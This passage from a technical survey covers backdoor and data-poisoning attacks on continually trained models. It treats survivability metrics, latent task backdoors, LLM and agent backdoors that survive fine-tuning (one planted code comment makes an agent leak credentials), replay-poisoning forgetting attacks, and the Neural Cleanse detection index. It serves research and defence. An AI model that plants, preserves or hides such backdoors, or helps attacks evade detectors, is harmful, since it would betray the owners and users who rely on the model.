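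In *BadGCL*, a few percentage points of noise could change which attacks count as having survived. Eight older attacks on graph models ended the paper's 35 two-class tasks near chance level, seven of them slightly above 50%. Each of those seven would have a survivability of at least 34, unless it had dipped below the 50% threshold earlier. With a regularisation-based learning method, five of the eight ended above 50% on the two-class tests, and the other three ended between 46.8% and 49.6%.

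A better threshold applies the earlier correction for guessing. If a backdoor must control a share $b$ of triggered inputs to count as alive, and $g$ is again the chance level, the threshold becomes

$$\gamma=g+(1-g)\,b .$$

When $b$ is 50%, the threshold is 75% if $g$ is 50% and 51.5% if $g$ is 3%. The threshold may change as the model forgets, because $g$ can change.

### Persistence under six continual-learning methods

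Guo and colleagues designed their latent task backdoor to outlast later training. The attacker controls the training of a single task and places the backdoor in neurons that matter for that task, because these neurons tend to change little during later training. In the main experiment, the attacker put a black square on 5% of the first task's images, and all later tasks used clean data.

The experiment covered six learning methods. Besides EWC and A-GEM, they were SI, a regularisation method similar to EWC; XdG, which activates a different set of neurons for each task; LwF, which trains the model to keep giving its old answers; and DGR, a form of generative replay. Alongside the two-class tasks of SplitMNIST and SplitCIFAR10, the experiment used PermutedMNIST, which has ten tasks with all ten digits in each. The table gives ASR, then clean accuracy, in per cent, for a small convolutional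 network (CNN) and a larger network, ResNet18:

| Method | CNN, SplitMNIST | CNN, PermutedMNIST | CNN, SplitCIFAR10 | ResNet18, SplitMNIST | ResNet18, PermutedMNIST | ResNet18, SplitCIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 95 / 92 | 93 / 82 | 91 / 76 | 93 / 96 | 93 / 86 | 90 / 80 |
| EWC | 93 / 91 | 85 / 80 | 91 / 83 | 91 / 92 | 89 / 88 | 90 / 82 |
| XdG | 94 / 91 | 90 / 82 | 88 / 85 | 93 / 91 | 92 / 79 | 82 / 78 |
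| LwF | 91 / 92 | 92 / 85 | 84 / 81 | 91 / 98 | 93 / 91 | 90 / 83 |
| DGR | 92 / 93 | 91 / 26 | 94 / 52 | 89 / 91 | 91 / 35 | 89 / 63 |
| A-GEM | 91 / 93 | 89 / 81 | 89 / 86 | 90 / 93 | 85 / 85 | 93 / 88 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is between 82% and 95% throughout. Replay methods let the parameters move much further than regularisation methods do, yet average ASR on the small network was almost the same for both groups (90.7% and 90.6%). The total movement of the parameters is therefore a poor predictor of whether a backdoor persists, although Guo and colleagues also adjusted the attack to suit replay methods.

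The backdoor's survival depends more on which parameters move. In a run with A-GEM, 200 neurons that were important for the first task changed by 0.05 on average over the later tasks, while 200 random neurons changed by 0.36. The attack's loss stayed low when the attacker used the important neurons, but rose sharply from the second task onwards when the attacker used random ones. This result held across twenty random seeds and is the paper's most direct evidence about why the backdoor persists.

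Guo and colleagues also compared their attacks with three older ones on a ResNet18 trained on SplitCIFAR10 with LwF. Their latent attack had an average ASR of 90%, and their blind task backdoor had 92%. Of the older attacks, BadNets averaged 75%, one with a varying trigger averaged 74%, and a clean-label attack averaged 73%.

The blind attack's 92% does not measure survival, because its altered training code runs during every task and the poisoning never stops. The latent attack stops poisoning after one task, but its attacker controls that task's training, while a BadNets attacker only alters data. This greater control may explain some of the 15-point difference.

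Each task had only two classes, so ordinary errors may also account for part of every ASR. If a model without the backdoor would mislabel 15% of the triggered images, an ASR of 75% means the backdoor controls about 71% of them. If that model would guess at random, the backdoor controls 50%. For an ASR of 90%, the figures are 88% and 80%, so the latent attack stays ahead under either assumption.

### A high ASR on a model that barely works

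In the table, the small network trained with generative replay (DGR) on PermutedMNIST has an ASR of 91% and an accuracy of 26%. The attack did not cause the low accuracy, since the same network reached only 22% without it. But a model this inaccurate might give the target label to many inputs whether or not they contain the trigger, so the trigger may not account for all of the 91%.

A rough calculation shows how much of the 91% this could explain. Suppose that a tenth of the digits belong to the target class, and that the model classifies all of those correctly, along with 18% of the others, and assigns the rest to the target class. Its accuracy would be 26%, and it would give the target label to 82% of untriggered digits from other classes. The backdoor would then have to control only about half of the triggered inputs to reach 91%. If the model's errors were instead spread evenly over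 the classes, it would have to control about 90%.

Measuring the share of untriggered inputs that receive the target label can distinguish these cases, which accuracy and attack success rate cannot. Even if the backdoor is intact, the result matters little in practice, because few owners would deploy a digit classifier that is wrong three times out of four.

### One photograph and an average of 75%

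Guo and colleagues illustrate the failure of the three older attacks with heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a model's answer. In a triggered photograph of a dog, the trigger has the most influence at first and the model answers "cat", but after a few tasks the dog's face has the most influence and the model answers "dog". In a second set of heat maps, for models trained with generative replay, this change happens at the second task for the clean-label attack, the third for BadNets and the fourth for the attack with a varying trigger.

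Yet the same three attacks each had an average ASR between 73% and 75% under LwF. The two findings are compatible, because a single photograph can only show whether the attack worked on that photograph. At a checkpoint where ASR is 75%, the attack fails on one triggered photograph in four, and a heat map of one of those photographs would suggest that the attack no longer works.

An attack success rate (ASR) averaged over tasks doesn't show whether a backdoor survives further training, because the average can hide a late collapse. Guo and colleagues describe a significant decline, but showing that a backdoor has failed requires comparing the final ASR over the whole test set with that of a clean baseline.

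Average ASR can overstate how well a persistent attack lasts, too. In a ten-task experiment on text, the latent backdoor's ASR averaged 93.4% but was 85% in the last task.

### When the model chooses among all classes

The latent attack's persistence has not carried over to class-incremental learning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (ICML 2026) argues that the most advanced earlier attack does not persist in this setting because it relies on neurons that stay stable from task to task, and here those neurons change.

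The measurements in *BadGCL* agree with this, at least for an adaptation of the latent attack to graph data. Across two data sets and three learning methods, the attack's final ASR was between 78% and 85% when the model was given the task, and between 3% and 6% when it was not. Some of the backdoor may remain even in the second case, hidden by newer classes with higher scores, as the previous section explained.

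The attack proposed in the ICML paper places the backdoor in the network's early layers, where the paper finds that knowledge of old tasks is better preserved. The paper reports a high final ASR for this attack on every benchmark, while the comparison attacks degraded substantially.

But the attack also searches for one trigger that works on many successive states of a substitute model, and such a trigger might also work on an unpoisoned model. *Attack On Prompt* (2024) describes this problem. Its trigger withstood a long series of updates, but a clean model also assigned the triggered images to the target class with dominant scores. The trigger had become an adversarial pattern, and its designers had to change the training objective to prevent this. Optimised triggers therefore need the clean-baseline test at every checkpoint.

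### Why clean training can leave a backdoor intact

*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) treats ordinary backdoor training as a small case of continual learning, with the backdoor as the first task and ordinary classification as the second. A ResNet18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data learned the BadNets backdoor within 10 epochs (passes through the data), when its accuracy was still 71%. Its accuracy then rose to 94% by epoch 100.

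They then separated the two stages, training for 10 epochs on poisoned data followed by 100 epochs on clean data only. At the end, ASR was still 100% and accuracy was 91%. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also trained in two stages and reached accuracy and ASR comparable to joint training.

The 100-epoch result seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, whose backdoors faded within 14 updates of five epochs each. Drift in the training data probably explains the difference. Once a network fits its clean data well, more of the same data changes its parameters little, so the backdoor can stay, whereas rotated or recoloured images keep changing the parameters. The theorem for convex losses predicts removal even without drift, so the 100-epoch result shows that its prediction can fail for a deep network.

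Zhang and colleagues explain the persistence by orthogonality. For small changes in the parameters, a network's output on a triggered input $x_b$ changes approximately as follows:

$$f(x_b,\theta_c)\approx f(x_b,\theta_b)+\nabla_\theta f(x_b,\theta_b)^{\top}(\theta_c-\theta_b).$$

Here $\theta_b$ is the state after learning the backdoor and $\theta_c$ is the state after the clean stage. If the clean stage moves the parameters at right angles to the gradient, the last term is zero and the response to the trigger stays the same. When the movement is not exactly at right angles, a second result shows that the squared error on triggered inputs after the clean stage is at most twice the error before that stage plus twice the average squared change in output. If both quantities are 0.01, the new error is at most 0.04.

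To measure orthogonality, Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradients over 1,024 clean and 1,024 triggered images and computed the angle between the two averages. They treat about 70 degrees or more as roughly orthogonal. They also measured linearity, which is how well a straight-line relation predicts the outputs of the backdoor's neurons from their inputs, with 1 as a perfect fit. At epoch 100, BadNets had an angle of 79 degrees and a linearity of 0.99. A composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary image features, had an angle of 43 degrees and a linearity of 0.68.

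The theory implies that the composite backdoor could fade faster in clean training, but the experiment with separate stages used only BadNets, so it did not test this. The angle also doesn't explain why survivability rises and falls with the poison rate. For a patch trigger, the angle hardly changed, measuring 78, 79 and 80 degrees at poison rates of 1%, 10% and 50%.

The scores are more directly relevant to deliberate removal. Fine-pruning, which removes selected neurons and then retrains the model, reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.5% but that of the composite attack only to 91%. So the BadNets backdoor, which had lasted through 100 epochs of clean training, was easy to remove on purpose. But the angle predicts removal imperfectly. An attack named SIG, with an angle of 72 degrees, kept an ASR of 79% after fine-pruning.

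### Language models under repeated fine-tuning

Cui and colleagues planted backdoors in small language models through a sentiment-classification task. They fine-tuned the models first on clean sentiment data, then on programming and mathematics. The table shows five of their results. BadNet adds a fixed trigger to training examples, BadNet-CE uses a trigger optimised for a strong initial response, and BadEdit edits the model's parameters directly. Their own attack, P-Trojan, chooses a trigger for which training on clean data also tends to strengthen the backdoor.

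| Model and attack | ASR at release | After clean sentiment data | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-1B, BadNet | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadNet | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadNet-CE | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results in the last column depend on replay, because the second round also included clean sentiment examples. When Cui and colleagues left them out, P-Trojan's final ASR on the Qwen model was 67%, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 88% to 81%. Replay can thus preserve a backdoor even when no replayed example contains the trigger, so a persistence figure is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies what the owner replayed.

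Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested larger models working as software-engineering agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. A comment in a code file made the agent issue a command that would send secret credentials to an attacker. The attack success rate was 100% at release for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. It fell to 8%, 20% and 7% after 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks, then left it almost unchanged at 7%, 20% and 8%.

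In another test, which placed the trigger as early as possible, ASR for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the rise could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would recur. They also tested 100 matching inputs without the trigger, a control that was missing for the digit classifier with 26% accuracy. None of these inputs produced the malicious command at any checkpoint during reinforcement learning, so the remaining ASR of 7% to 20% is a response to the trigger.

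With γ at 50%, all three backdoors would have a survivability of zero. But an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high ASR. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts with an ASR of 20%, and an 18% chance with an ASR of 2%. For an agent that can leak credentials, a sensible threshold is far below 50%.

Zhan and colleagues also looked for properties that predict survival. ASR at release is of little use because it was 100% for all three models. The backdoor's loss, which is lower when the model gives the malicious command more probability, continues to fall after ASR reaches 100%. Among variants of the 7-billion-parameter model with similar gradient alignment, ASR after fine-tuning was 23% for those with the highest loss and up to 95% for those with the lowest.

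The other predictor was the alignment between the gradients of clean training and of the backdoor. One clean step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,G_{\text{backdoor}}^{\top}G_{\text{clean}} .$$

Clean training strengthens the backdoor when the product is positive and weakens it when the product is negative. The orthogonality bound of Zhang and colleagues uses the square of the overlap, so it does not depend on the sign. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues described in the previous section, the ordinary backdoor had a gradient similarity of 0.20 and fell to 70% ASR, while the P-Trojan backdoor had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. These similarities correspond to angles of about 78 and 53 degrees, so the less orthogonal backdoor lasted longer.

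Neither account is complete. That backdoor weakened despite a positive gradient similarity of 0.20, probably because gradients change over many steps and a measurement at release covers only the first. In a network trained on images, BadNets had almost the same gradient angle and did not weaken over 100 epochs, although the two papers compute gradients at different places in the model. For now, gradient measurements can help explain why a backdoor survived, but they do not replace testing ASR after each update.

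## Attacks whose success is lost accuracy on earlier tasks

A backdoor can also cause damage by disappearing from the model. In *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) attacked models that use generative replay, making them learn each new task well but forget it soon afterwards. The damage is low accuracy on ordinary inputs from earlier tasks, and the finished model doesn't need to see a trigger for this to happen. Clean accuracy therefore measures the attack's success, and a high ASR can mean that the attack failed.

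### Why losing the trigger causes forgetting

In this setting, the model owner keeps no old data and trains a separate generator, called a replayer, on each task. The attacker can alter only the current task's data and has no access to the classifier, the replayer or the replayed images.

Suppose the first task is telling cats from dogs. The attacker adds input-aware triggers to some dog photographs and labels them "cat", and adds triggers to some cat photographs and labels them "dog". The classifier learns to swap the label when a trigger is present, so it still classifies plain photographs correctly. The replayer learns from the same photographs but reproduces them imperfectly, and triggers that depend on the image are hard to reproduce. When the owner later uses it to generate cats, some of the images show dogs with no trigger. The next classifier learns from these mislabelled images and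 gets worse at telling real cats from dogs.

A replayer that copied its training data exactly would defeat this attack. It would reproduce the triggers and their wrong labels, so the next classifier would learn the backdoor and remain accurate on photographs without triggers. Randomly varying the trigger isn't enough to prevent the copying. When Kang and colleagues put randomly coloured shapes at random positions in the images, a generator reproduced them easily.

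### Three objectives and how to measure them

Kang and colleagues wanted their attack to be effective, stealthy and robust. An effective attack lowers accuracy on a task after the model moves on to the next one. A stealthy attack does this without lowering accuracy on the current task. A robust attack withstands the owner's defences. Kang and colleagues tested robustness by filtering the replayed images and then measuring accuracy on earlier tasks again.

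Simple label flipping fails the second requirement. Flipping 25% of the labels without changing the images reduced accuracy on the current task to below 20% from the second task onwards, compared with 100% without an attack.

Stealth in this sense means passing an accuracy check on one task, and it lasts only until the next task begins. Kang and colleagues argue that by then it is too late, because the old data is gone. The owner may be unable to repair the model, but detecting the damage is easier, since a few hundred saved test images would reveal a fall in accuracy from nearly 100% to 25%. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (2022) argues that covert attacks on past tasks are possible because accuracy on those tasks is untraceable, but it is untraceable only if the owner has saved no test images.

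Even the check on the current task may use poisoned images. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that owners usually split each new task's data into training and validation sets, so an attacker who poisons the data poisons both. In its experiments, accuracy looked reasonable on the poisoned validation set but was much lower on clean test images. Kang and colleagues measured current-task accuracy on clean images, but a poisoned validation set would probably not expose their attack either, because a backdoored classifier gives triggered images the same wrong labels they have in that set.

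### Accuracy on earlier tasks

The main experiments used split-MNIST and split-CIFAR-10. Without replay, accuracy on a task fell to 0% once the next task began. Complete forgetting therefore means 0% accuracy in these experiments, whereas a model given the task's identity would still get 50% by guessing.

The paper's poison ratio counts only images with both a trigger and a wrong label. The attacker also adds triggers to other images but leaves their labels correct, which teaches the classifier that one image's trigger does not work on another. Counting both groups, the main setting altered 40% of the training images rather than 25%. The table shows both figures and the approximate accuracy on earlier tasks:

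| Tasks | Mislabelled images | All altered images | Accuracy with clean replay | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | 25% | 40% | High | 25% |
| Split-MNIST | 15% | 25% | High | 30% |
| Split-MNIST | 5% | 10% | High | Above 70% |
| Split-MNIST, different surrogate | 5% | 10% | 90% | 35% |
| Split-CIFAR-10 | 25% | 40% | Partly preserved | 0% |
| Clothing, then digits | 25% | 40% | 66% | 17% |

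In the main split-MNIST experiment, accuracy on the current task stayed near 100%. On split-CIFAR-10 it matched the level without an attack.

Replay preserves some tasks better than others, so the same final accuracy can represent different amounts of damage. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of replay's benefit that the attack destroys:

$$D=\frac{a_{\text{clean replay}}-a_{\text{attacked replay}}}{a_{\text{clean replay}}-a_{\text{no replay}}} .$$

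Each $a$ is accuracy on earlier tasks. In the experiment with clothing and digits, accuracy without replay was 14%, so $D$ is 49/52, or 94%. On split-CIFAR-10, $D$ is 100% because the attacked model did no better than a model without replay. For the split-MNIST run with the different surrogate, $D$ is 61%.

That last run is hard to reconcile with the other run that mislabelled 5% of the images. The attacker designs the triggers with a surrogate, a substitute for the owner's classifier. Accuracy on earlier tasks stayed above 70% when the surrogate had the same kind of architecture as the real classifier, but fell to 35% when the architectures differed, even though the difference should have made the attack harder. Kang and colleagues present the 35% result as evidence that the attack works without knowledge of the architecture, but they do not explain why it worked better. Random variation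 between runs is one possible reason, and the paper does not state how many runs either figure represents, so the damage from mislabelling 5% of the images remains uncertain.

### Do wrong labels explain the whole loss?

Kang and colleagues also estimated how many replayed images had wrong labels. They used a separate network, trained on clean digits, to classify images from the replayers after the fifth split-MNIST task. Its label differed from the replayer's for 24% of the images, a rate they describe as not that high.

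This low figure makes the fall to 25% accuracy harder to explain. Their table of results implies that most images of each digit had the correct label, from 64% of the nines to 95% of the zeros. A classifier that learned the most common label for each digit would still label all ten correctly.

Poor image quality may account for some of the loss. Kang and colleagues suggest that images of the wrong class contaminate what the replayer learns about each digit, and that the replayer turns the triggers into noise. The separate network may also have misclassified some of these distorted images. Training the classifier on clean digits with the same pattern of wrong labels would be a useful control. If accuracy on earlier tasks stayed high, the main cause would be the images rather than the labels.

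### When an ASR of zero accompanies success

Two experiments on split-MNIST tested whether the replayer drops the triggers. In the first, Kang and colleagues trained detectors to recognise either a fixed white square or an input-aware trigger. When the training images contained the square, about the same share of the generated images contained it. When 90% of the training images had input-aware triggers, only 40% of the generated images had a detectable trigger. The detectors were 97% accurate, but they may have missed triggers that the replayer had distorted.

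The second experiment measured attack success rate (ASR). The researchers put triggers and wrong labels on 25% of the images and trained a replayer on the result. They then trained a new classifier from scratch on the replayer's output and tested it on triggered images. ASR was 100% for the fixed square trigger and zero for the input-aware trigger.

The fixed square would succeed as an ordinary backdoor and the input-aware trigger would fail, but the reverse is true for an attack that aims to cause forgetting. If the trigger survives replay, the next classifier can still associate the wrong labels with it and classify plain images correctly. Accuracy on plain images can fall when the trigger disappears but the wrong labels remain. By the survivability measure in the previous section, the backdoor in a successful forgetting attack would last zero updates.

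However, the runs that showed forgetting were separate from the ASR experiment and trained the model on several tasks in sequence. Kang and colleagues define ASR in this experiment as the share of triggered images that the classifier gets wrong. A score of zero means that the new classifier labelled the triggered images correctly, although its training data came from a poisoned replayer. Because this untargeted measure also counts errors from forgetting, a classifier with 25% accuracy on plain images would score about 75% even if the trigger had no effect.

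To measure both effects on the same model, a tester can take the targeted ASR, subtract the rate at which plain images receive the same label, and read the result alongside accuracy:

| Trigger's effect after replay | Accuracy on earlier tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Close to clean replay | The backdoor survived and caused no extra forgetting |
| None | Close to clean replay | Neither the backdoor nor the forgetting attack worked |
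| None | Far below clean replay | The replayer lost the trigger and the model forgot the task |
| Strong | Far below clean replay | The backdoor survived, but the model also forgot the task |

A low ASR cannot distinguish the second row from the third, so accuracy has to establish whether the forgetting attack succeeded.

### Evidence about strong defenders

The paper's abstract describes the attack as "sustaining strong defenders". The paper discusses two defences, Neural Cleanse and an outlier filter, but reports test results only for the filter.

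In Kang and colleagues' algorithm, the defender runs Neural Cleanse on the classifier after each task, but their experiments omit this step. They argue that Neural Cleanse, which searches for one reusable pattern, cannot find triggers that each work on only one image. They cite experiments by Nguyen and Tran, who introduced the input-aware attack in 2020. The argument is plausible, but Kang and colleagues adapted the attack to sequential training with replay, and evidence about the original attack doesn't establish how Neural Cleanse would perform on their models.

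Even a scan that detects the backdoor might not prevent the forgetting. The replayer trains on the same poisoned data as the classifier, so if the owner repaired only the classifier, the replayer would still produce mislabelled images during later tasks. The owner would have to discard the replayer too. A scan made several tasks later might correctly find no backdoor from the first task, even though the model's accuracy on that task had already collapsed.

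The second defence was a ν-SVM, which flags unusual examples, with ν controlling the share it flags. Kang and colleagues applied it to the internal features of replayed images, with ν at 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. On split-MNIST it helped a little, especially with ν near 0.25, but accuracy on earlier tasks still fell below 50%. On split-CIFAR-10 accuracy fell almost to zero at all three settings. The filter had easily caught clean images with flipped labels, so the replayed images were harder to identify than ordinary mislabelled ones.

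This filter did not restore accuracy at the tested settings. The results do not show how many mislabelled images it removed or how many good ones it discarded, though the separate digit network could have estimated both. The experiment also needs a run that applies the same filter to clean replay, because discarding up to 35% of the replayed images might cause some forgetting by itself.

Kang and colleagues also applied their filter late. They describe a defender who can examine both the current task's data and the replayed images, but they filtered only the replayed images. Filtering the current data, which contains the original triggers and wrong labels, might stop the replayer from learning them. Until someone tests this, the evidence supports saying that the attack resists one late filter, but not that it resists strong defenders in general.

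The choice of filter can change the result greatly. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, tested four filters on a different forgetting attack, which makes small changes to images without changing their labels. The attacker had altered 1% of the images in a task from split-CIFAR-10, and each filter could discard 5% of the data. Using features from a network trained on the first task, the filters found these shares of the altered images:

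| Filter | Altered images found |
|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 57.7% |
| Distance from the class average | 4.5% |
| Local outlier factor | 2.9% |
| Isolation forest | 2.6% |

Discarding images at random would find about 5%, so three of the filters were no better than chance. The one-class SVM found only 16.9% when run on raw pixels instead of features. A test with any one of these combinations would have misled readers about how detectable the attack was.

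### How other forgetting attacks measure success

*Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) used backdoor poisoning to force forgetting, including in models with generative replay. Kang and colleagues' attack came later, although they describe it as the first poisoning attack to promote catastrophic forgetting in continual learning. It differs by exploiting the replayer's failure to preserve the trigger.

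Liu and Ditzler measure accuracy on one chosen earlier task and compare it with accuracy on the others. In their experiments on split-MNIST with generative replay, the attacker poisoned 1% of the data in the fourth and fifth tasks to make the model forget the first. Accuracy on the first task fell from 87% to 72% under their main attack. It fell to 23% when the attacker instead inserted mislabelled images from the first task. Accuracy on the fifth task stayed at 98% in both cases.

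Label flipping can pass an accuracy check on the current task if the mislabelled images come from an older task. But the attacker needs access to old images, which may look out of place in the new data. In a test on rotated zeros and ones, a filter that measured distance from the class average found 98% of the mislabelled images but only 8% of the images from a subtler, less damaging attack.

Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, use a broader score, backward transfer, which is the earlier forgetting measure with its sign reversed. They also report accuracy on the newest task and compare two kinds of attacker. A "reckless" attacker tries only to cause forgetting, while a "cautious" one also tries to keep accuracy on the newest task high. For EWC on miniImageNet, a set of photographs divided into ten tasks, the results at the larger of two noise limits were:

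| Data in the last task | Forgetting, in points | Accuracy on the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.9 | 56.8% |
| Random noise | 14.6 | 58.0% |
| Cautious attack | 27.9 | 32.2% |
| Reckless attack | 34.4 | 22.5% |

Random noise is a useful control because it caused almost 11 points of extra forgetting without any careful design. The cautious attack caused 24 points more forgetting than clean data, but only about 13 points more than noise. The attack also reduced accuracy on the newest task by almost 25 points, so it would probably fail the stealth requirement that Kang and colleagues set.

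*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) measures detectability separately from damage. The attacker can choose which stored examples are replayed but cannot change their images or labels. An auditor checks whether the mix of classes in the replayed data stays close to the expected mix. The paper compares two versions of the attack on split-CIFAR-10, using a basic replay method and five seeds. One reduced final accuracy from 50.4% to 29.3% and exceeded the auditor's limit in 0.2% of time windows. The other reduced accuracy to 25.1% but exceeded its limit in 6% of windows. The limits are not exactly equivalent, because the two versions use different measures of distance from the expected mix, but reporting audit violations alongside damage still shows a trade-off that accuracy alone would hide.

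An attack can also damage tasks that the model has not yet learned, and a forgetting score does not measure that damage. Pawlak and colleagues corrupted the images of one of the two classes in the third split-CIFAR-10 task, using a learning method that keeps no old examples. At the end of the sequence, accuracy on clean test images had fallen by 18.5 points on the two earlier tasks and by 13.7 points on the two later ones. When they trained on all the classes together, the same corruption changed accuracy on the unpoisoned classes by less than half a point, so the damage to other tasks thus depended on learning them in sequence.

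Pawlak and colleagues also tested a detector on a collection in which 8% of the tasks were poisoned. It found 60% of attacks of this kind, and 86.2% of its decisions were correct. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been correct 92% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of detection when attacks are rare.

Kluss and Bunzel's *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) focuses on this harm to new learning. In one experiment, they labeled images of one digit as another digit that the model had not yet learned, which reduced accuracy on the later digit by up to 62 points. They compared ten runs each of attacked and unattacked models, and measured forgetting separately from accuracy on the task the attacker wanted to block. Some of their other attacks reduced accuracy on the current task almost to zero, which an owner with clean test images would notice immediately.

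Kluss and Bunzel did not run a detector, but they call their subtler image changes inconspicuous because people would find them hard to see and because the attacker altered fewer than half of the images in each task (43% to 48%).

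## Neural Cleanse: what it computes and when its score misleads

Many papers on backdoor attacks support claims of stealth with a single number, the Neural Cleanse anomaly index. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the index as part of a method for finding and removing backdoors in finished models. The defender needs the model, some correctly labelled clean images and enough computing power to run a search for every class, but doesn't need the training data or any input containing the trigger. Some later papers call the method "neural cleansing".

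Neural Cleanse estimates, for each class, the smallest change that would make the model assign every image to that class, then checks whether one class needs an unusually small change. In the cat-and-dog example, suppose the model has now learned all ten classes and the white square covers 16 pixels. Changing those pixels is enough to make the model label any image "cat", so the smallest change for "cat" is 16 pixels or fewer. The smallest change for "lorry" is probably much larger, because the model has no such shortcut to that class.

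### From a mask to an anomaly index

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern and a mask. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original colour. Together they turn an image $x$ into

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For each class $t$, the defender searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

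$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1 .$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean images, and the first term is small when the model $f$ assigns the altered images to class $t$. The second term penalises large masks. The L1 norm $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, so 16 fully replaced pixels and 32 half-replaced pixels both have a norm of 16. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the model assigns more than 99% of the altered images to class $t$.

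The searches produce one norm per class, $n_1,\dots,n_K$. The defender takes their median $M$, and then the median of their distances from $M$, which is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of class $k$ is

$$a_k=\frac{|n_k-M|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}},\qquad \text{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_j|n_j-M| .$$

One unusual class hardly changes the median, but it could inflate the standard deviation enough to escape notice. The constant 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. The defender flags only classes whose index exceeds 2 and whose norm is below the median.

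In a scan of one backdoored traffic-sign model, the median norm was 64.47, the scaled deviation was 13.24 and the norm for class 33 was 16.12. The index of that class is therefore

$$\frac{64.47-16.12}{13.24}=3.65 ,$$

and it was the only class flagged. These images have 1,024 pixels, so the flagged mask is equivalent to replacing 1.6% of the image, compared with 6.3% for the median mask. The figure of 13.24 already includes the constant. Anyone who multiplied it by 1.4826 again would get an index of only 2.46.

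The index also has a maximum for small masks, because a norm cannot be negative. This maximum is the median divided by the scaled deviation, which is 4.87 in this scan. If the norms vary so much that the scaled deviation is more than half the median, no trigger, however small, can reach an index of 2.

### Detection and removal in the original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and had a BadNets backdoor with a white square as its trigger. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier study of the Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The two Trojan models had the same clean original, so the experiment included only five distinct clean models.

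The scans also flagged classes without a backdoor: 23 in a model that recognised 1,283 people, and one in a Trojan model. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because these classes are unusually easy to attack and repairing them lowered accuracy by less than one point. Their argument is reasonable if the owner intends to repair the model anyway, but these classes are still false alarms in a measurement of detection.

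To remove a backdoor, they added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of a small set of training images, kept the correct labels, and trained for one epoch. For comparison, they repeated this with the attacker's real trigger and with clean images only. The table shows how often the attacker's trigger worked before and after:

| Model | Before | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
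|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan, square trigger | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan, watermark trigger | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Training with the reconstructed trigger reduced accuracy by at most 3.6 points, on traffic signs. The last column is consistent with the earlier evidence that a BadNets backdoor can remain after clean training.

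The reconstructed trigger sometimes differed from the attacker's. For digits, the search recovered a slightly smaller version of the white square, with a norm of 12 instead of 16. For the Trojan model with a square trigger, it found a mask in a different part of the image, with a norm of 311 compared with 3,481 for the real trigger. Detection still worked because the model contained a smaller shortcut than the attacker's trigger.

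In another test on the same Trojan model, Wang and colleagues pruned the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger's attack success rate fell to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who measured removal with only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair was nearly complete.

Later removal results were less favourable. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) gave the defender clean images equal to 1% of the training set and allowed an accuracy loss of at most 2 points. Under those conditions, repair with Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of BadNets to 13% on CIFAR-10 but only to 83% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

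### Why a two-class task always scores 0.67

With two classes, the anomaly index is the same for every model. Suppose the norms are 20 and 60. The median is 40, both norms are 20 away from it, and the MAD is therefore 20 as well. The index is 20 divided by 1.4826 × 20, or 0.67. The same cancellation happens for any two different norms $n_1<n_2$:

$$\frac{M-n_1}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}=\frac{(n_2-n_1)/2}{1.4826\,(n_2-n_1)/2}=\frac{1}{1.4826}\approx 0.67 .$$

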